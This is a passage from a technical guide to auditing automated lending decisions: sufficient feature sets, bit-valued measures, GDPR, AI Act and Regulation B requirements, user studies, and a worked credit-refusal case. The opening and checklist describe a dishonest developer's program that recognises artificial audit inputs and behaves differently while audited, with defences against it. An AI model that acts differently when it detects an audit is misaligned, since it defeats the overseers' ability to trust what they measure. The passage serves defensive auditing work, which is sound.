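An auditor examines a refused applicant whose x3 is 0, holds x3 fixed and draws every other input independently. If half of the draws belong to the favoured group, the decision changes in only one draw in 2,048. A test with 299 draws has an 86% chance of finding no change, in which case the auditor would certify x3 as 99% sufficient. The certificate would be correct for those draws, although x3 has no effect on any real applicant.

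Several defences follow from how the attack works:

- **Use real decisions.** A code-length audit of past decisions contains no artificial inputs for the program to recognise. If group membership and x3 are unrelated among real applicants, and half belong to the favoured group, membership saves one bit per decision and x3 saves none. The auditor still has to check whether membership is a proxy for another field.
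- **Make the completions realistic.** Conditional draws help only if the program can't recognise them. The auditor can train a classifier to distinguish completions from real applications. If it succeeds, a dishonest developer's program could succeed too.
- **Cover every input.** A verifier with access to the whole program would reject x3 as a strictly sufficient set, because at least one realistic completion changes the decision. This works for small models, and only if the allowed changes include such completions.
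- **Restrict what the model sees.** In the Merlin-Arthur method, the classifier receives only the selected features, even for real cases, so there is no separate treatment of full applications to hide.

None of these helps if the developer gives the auditor a different program from the one in use. The auditor should therefore rerun a sample of past applications and confirm that the decisions match the lender's records.

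### A checklist

The order matters, because a model that recognises artificial inputs can invalidate the later tests.

1. Rerun past cases to confirm that the program is the one in use, and compare its behaviour on real and artificial inputs.
2. Randomise the model's weights and check that the explanation changes.
3. Hide the values and try to predict the decision from the choice of features alone. Then check for encoding with EVAL-X and the STRIPE-X penalty.
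4. Test the selected features on new draws with at least two kinds of replacement, and compare them with random sets of the same size.
5. Search for an equally small set that supports a different decision.
6. Look for sufficient sets that omit the features shown, and for minimal ones that include a protected attribute.

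## Using these measures to audit high-stakes decisions

An explanation that passes these tests must still answer a question someone is entitled to ask. In Europe and the United States, people refused by an automated system have a legal right to reasons. The law does not require a number of bits, so an auditor has to know which measurements can be turned into reasons.

### What the law requires

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the dispute in case C-203/22, which its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles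 it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It added that it might be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, lists a credit profile among the results that people can ask to have explained.

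A count of bits could not meet this standard, because "the refusal depended on 6 bits" does not identify any of the data used. A sufficient set identifies some of the data, but it may leave out other data the program used. In the five-feature lending rule, x1 and x3 are enough to fix applicant B's refusal, although the rule also reads the other three features. With conditional draws, the set may even include a field the program never reads, which would not describe the procedure "actually applied". An auditor following this ruling should therefore use independent draws and list every field the program reads. The court's suggestion about different data corresponds to a contrastive reason, such as that B would have been approved if x1 and x2 had both been 1. For a field like income, the explanation should also give the size of the change needed.

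A firm that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. An auditor working for the authority or the court may therefore see far more than the customer.

The EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask an organisation that uses certain high-risk AI systems for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, but applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Programs that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's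 *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Programs that flag medical scans usually count as high-risk because they are medical devices, but a different annex covers those, so Article 86 would not normally apply.

When an employee makes the final decision, an auditor can still measure how closely the decisions track the program's recommendations. The auditor compares how many bits it takes to encode the decisions with and without the recommendations. Suppose employees approve half of all applicants, and their decisions match the recommendation 95% of the time, whether it is to approve or reject. Each decision then takes 1 bit to encode without the recommendation and 0.29 bits with it, a reduction of 0.71 bits. This doesn't show that employees deferred to the program, since they might have reached the same decisions alone.

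It is unclear whether people can already rely on Article 86 of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act but left the article unchanged, which suggests that the right has been in force since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave the same date for Article 86 before the amendments. But the amendments postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so a lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

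A transitional rule exempts operators of high-risk systems already in service before the postponed rules take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the rule could leave a private lender's unchanged credit model outside Article 86 indefinitely. For now, the GDPR ruling gives a refused applicant a firmer basis for requesting an explanation.

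In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not sufficient, and a number of bits would be even less informative. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

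A sufficient set of up to four fields fits this format, provided the lender scored each field and each one counted against the applicant. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons, both of which compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, either among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. A lender would have to check that sufficient sets do so, but a neural network may have no separate score for each factor to compare.

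### Matching questions to measures

Answering most audit questions requires rerunning the program or comparing many decisions. The table assumes the program always gives the same output for the same input.

| Question | Measurement | What the result permits an auditor to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Did the program use this document at all? | Replace it with other applicants' documents and rerun the program | One changed score or decision proves that it did. If 299 random replacements change no decision, at most 1% of such replacements would (95% confidence). The program may still use the document, or find the same facts elsewhere. |
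| Which facts were enough for this decision? | A sufficient set, tested on new draws | These facts keep the decision the same in at least a share δ of draws from the stated distribution. Other sets may do so too. |
| Does the program read a protected attribute? | Change only that attribute and rerun | A changed output proves that it does. An unchanged output for one applicant says little about others. |
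| Is another field acting as a proxy? | Code length saved by the attribute alone, then a rerun with the suspected field shuffled among applicants | A reliable saving shows that the decisions are associated with the attribute. If shuffling the field shrinks the difference between groups, the program passes on some of the association through it. |
| Would another fact have changed the outcome? | A contrastive reason: change that fact and rerun | A changed decision proves that it would. Ruling this out means testing every allowed value or using a verifier. |

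When a language model samples its answers, a single changed answer may be due to chance, so the auditor has to compare approval rates over repeated runs.

The table omits noise bottlenecks and continuous masks because neither is enough by itself to answer any of these questions. They can help an auditor choose which region of a scan to change before running the classifier again. To check whether a scanner mark at the edge affected the diagnosis, covering the mark is a better start than making a heatmap.

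### Why a small number is no sign of fairness

A lender that approves every man and refuses every woman has a very simple program, in which a single feature determines each decision. If equal numbers of men and women apply, knowing an applicant's sex saves one bit per decision, the most that any attribute with two values can save. A lender that weighs ten financial fields and ignores sex would have larger sufficient sets, but its decisions could carry just as many bits about the input.

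Knowing whether an applicant belongs to a minority reduces uncertainty about the decision by fewer bits when the minority is smaller, even if the discrimination against each member is just as complete. If a lender refuses everyone in a minority that makes up 10% of applicants and approves everyone else, the reduction averages 0.47 bits per decision. For a minority of 1%, it averages 0.08 bits.

Partial discrimination produces smaller numbers still. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the two groups are equally large. Sex then carries 0.029 bits about the decision. In general, if two equally large groups have approval rates that differ by g, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

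I ≥ g² / (2 ln 2), and therefore g ≤ 1.18 √I.

Even if an auditor proves that sex carries at most 0.01 bits of information about the decision, approval rates for men and women could still differ by nearly 12 percentage points. The information grows with the square of the gap, so a gap that matters a great deal to applicants can amount to only a small fraction of a bit.

Zero bits would not prove fairness either. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply at each of a bank's two branches. One branch approves all the men and none of the women, and the other does the reverse. Men and women have the same approval rate across the bank, so knowing an applicant's sex saves no bits in predicting the decision. Once the branch is known, knowing the applicant's sex saves one full bit. The auditor should therefore report approval rates for each group, both overall and within categories such as branch or product,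 and use the bits mainly to find combinations worth examining.

A large difference doesn't settle the question either. It might arise from income or past defaults, which a lender may be allowed to consider.

### Whether explanations help people

An accurate explanation can still fail to help the person reading it. Bassan and colleagues report, citing three earlier studies, that sufficient and contrastive explanations have helped people predict a model's behaviour better than additive explanations did, which give each feature a score.

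One of these is the 2018 paper on Anchors by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. They asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what a model would do with new inputs, and to answer only when confident. People who had seen Anchors' nearly sufficient sets made more accurate predictions than people who had seen linear explanations or none, though they attempted fewer. This result is useful for audits because readers can at least see when a set of conditions applies. But the participants were students, and predicting a model's output is a different task from finding what is wrong with a lender's program. Another of the three, by Yin and Neubig, concerns contrastive explanations of language models, so it provides no evidence about sufficient sets.

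Hase and Bansal (2020) later got less encouraging results when they compared five kinds of explanation, including Anchors and LIME, for models of text and tabular data. One test measured how well people predicted the model's output before and after studying explanations. Another asked them to predict its output when the input changed. Across more than 2,000 responses, the only clear improvements came from LIME on tabular data and, in the second test, from a method that shows similar examples. Anchors had no clear effect in either test. People's ratings of the explanations also didn't predict which ones helped them, so the four physicians who preferred noise-bottleneck heatmaps for lung scans may not have learned anything from the heatmaps.

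Simpler explanations can also have drawbacks. In experiments with 3,800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people models that predicted apartment prices from either two or eight features. Only some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

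Finding an unsuspected fault is harder still. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on artificial cues, such as a blurred background, and confirmed that they did. They then tested whether several kinds of explanation, including heatmaps, would reveal the cue to someone who didn't know what it was. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it did not.

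None of these experiments gave people a number of bits, and there appears to be no published study in which auditors used a bit-valued measure to judge a model or find its faults. It is unknown, then, whether "0.16 bits" helps an auditor more than two approval rates. A useful trial would give auditors several lending models, some with planted faults, and compare how many faults they found with and without the bit figures. Until then, it seems sensible to keep bits for the technical calculations and give readers the named facts and percentages. The results on hidden cues also suggest listing suspected faults and testing each directly, rather than relying on a reviewer to spot them in an explanation.

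### The access an auditor needs

The choice of method often depends on what the lender will let the auditor do:

| Access | What the auditor can use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Past inputs and decisions | Code length, scores for single decisions, approval rates by group | Cannot show which of several related fields the program reads |
| Queries that return a decision | Sampling tests, contrastive reasons, a search of all small sets on a short form | The number of queries |
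| Queries that return scores or probabilities | Distortion in the score, probability ratios for language models | The vendor may round or withhold the values |
| Weights | Gradient-based masks, noise bottlenecks, verifiers, weight randomisation | Verifiers handle only fairly small models |
| Permission to retrain | Merlin-Arthur classifiers, removal tests with retraining | The result describes the new model |

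More access to a model does not always help an auditor more. If the model's input is a form with 14 fields, an auditor with unlimited queries can answer most of the questions in the earlier table without seeing the weights. An auditor who has all the weights of a large network still needs applicant records to choose a sensible replacement distribution.

When a program returns only a decision, it matters how fast the auditor can run it. A search that takes 940,000 runs would finish in about nine seconds on a computer that handles 100,000 runs per second, but would take 26 hours through an online service limited to ten runs per second. The auditor should agree in advance on a query allowance and a way to keep the lender from recognising which queries belong to the audit.

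EU authorities can compel some of this access. The European Commission's AI Office can order operators of the AI systems it supervises to provide access and explanations, and can appoint independent auditors, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documentation through the market surveillance authority, which may request it from the provider or the organisation using the system. An auditor can use the documentation to identify the fields and the program version, but still needs to run the program to test a sufficient set.

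Testing for discrimination also requires data about the protected attribute, which a lender may have avoided collecting. The amended AI Act lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, when it is strictly necessary and with safeguards. It doesn't give an outside auditor a general right to collect such data, so the auditor would probably have to work on behalf of the lender or an authority.

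### A credit refusal, from question to report

An invented case shows how an auditor can combine these measurements. A bank's program reads 14 fields and refuses a woman who earns €19,000 a year, missed two payments in the past year and owes €14,000. She wants to know why, and a regulator wants to know whether the program disadvantages women. Sex isn't one of the 14 fields, but the bank's customer records contain it.

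The auditor can run a copy of the program but cannot see its weights. Before starting, the auditor lists four results that will depend on random samples: whether the copy matches the program in use, whether the chosen facts are sufficient under each of two replacement distributions, and how far approval rates differ between men and women. To be 95% confident in all four together, the auditor allows each a 1.25% chance of error. For each of the first three, 437 trials without a change are enough to show that at most 1% of cases would change, because 0.99⁴³⁷ is just under 0.0125.

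To check the program, the auditor reruns 437 randomly chosen applications from the past year, and every decision matches the bank's records. The refused application also gives the same result.

**Finding the facts.** There are 470 sets of three or fewer fields. For each set, the auditor fixes those fields at the applicant's values and draws every other field independently from the past year's applications, repeating this 2,000 times. When income, missed payments and debt are fixed, all 2,000 draws end in refusal. With any other set, the decision changes in at least 4% of draws. This would almost never happen with a set that met the 99% standard, so three fields is the minimum for this standard and distribution. In the same runs, no set of three or fewer of her values makes approval more than 71% likely, so no set this small meets the standard for approval.

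The auditor tests the set with 437 new draws, and the refusal stands in all of them. She then makes another 437 draws with a generative model that fills in the other 11 fields with values consistent with the applicant's income, missed payments and debt. The refusal stands in all of these too. A classifier trained to distinguish these completed applications from real ones is right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, so a program built to behave differently during an audit would also have struggled to recognise them.

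**Finding what would have changed the decision.** With no missed payments and everything else the same, the program approves her. It also approves her if only her income rises and it reaches €24,500, according to tests in steps of €500. If only her debt is reduced, the program still refuses her at every step tested, even at zero debt. Debt is still in the sufficient set because it affects the decision for other combinations of the remaining fields.

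In random samples of 5,000 applications from men and 5,000 from women, the program approved 62% of the men's applications and 55% of the women's. Sex therefore carries about 0.0036 bits of information about the decision. The gap is 7 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 9.5 points at the level chosen in advance. Because the program doesn't read sex, the gap has to come through other fields. When the auditor shuffles employment type (full-time or part-time) among the applications and reruns them all, the gap shrinks to about 2 points.

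The auditor could also express the three facts in bits by grouping their values into bands. If 2% of applicants fall into the same three bands as this applicant, the facts amount to 5.6 bits. But "one applicant in 50" gives the same information, and more readers will understand it. To claim that people in those bands are usually refused, the auditor would also have to repeat the test with the three values varying within the bands.

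A defensible finding for the regulator could read:

> The program refused this application. Three of the 14 fields it reads were enough for the refusal: an income of €19,000, two missed payments in the past year and debts of €14,000. With these values fixed, the program still refuses in at least 99% of cases, whether we draw the other fields independently from the past year's applications or have a generative model fill them in to fit the three values. No smaller set of fields meets the 99% standard with independent draws. The program would have approved the application with either no missed payments or an income of €24,500, and no other change. In the past year it approved 55% of women and 62% of men, a gap of between 4.5 and 9.5 percentage points. The program does not read the applicant's sex, but much of the gap passes through employment type. We have not assessed whether the bank has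 a lawful reason to use that field. The copy we tested reproduced all 437 of the past decisions we sampled, so it differs from the bank's records in at most 1% of cases. We are 95% confident in this figure, both 99% figures and the range for the gap, taken together. We tested the three fields on new draws, and a classifier could barely distinguish the generated applications from real ones. We did not inspect the program's weights or check whether the applicant's recorded data are correct.

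The tests support the finding that three facts "were enough". It would be false to write that "the program considered only three facts", since the program reads 14 fields. Writing that "sex has a negligible effect of 0.004 bits" would hide a gap of 7 points.

The applicant needs a shorter version:

> We refused your application mainly because of your income, two missed payments in the past year and your existing debts. We would have approved it if you had missed no payments or if your income had been €24,500. Our program also used the 11 other items listed below. Please tell us if any of them are wrong.
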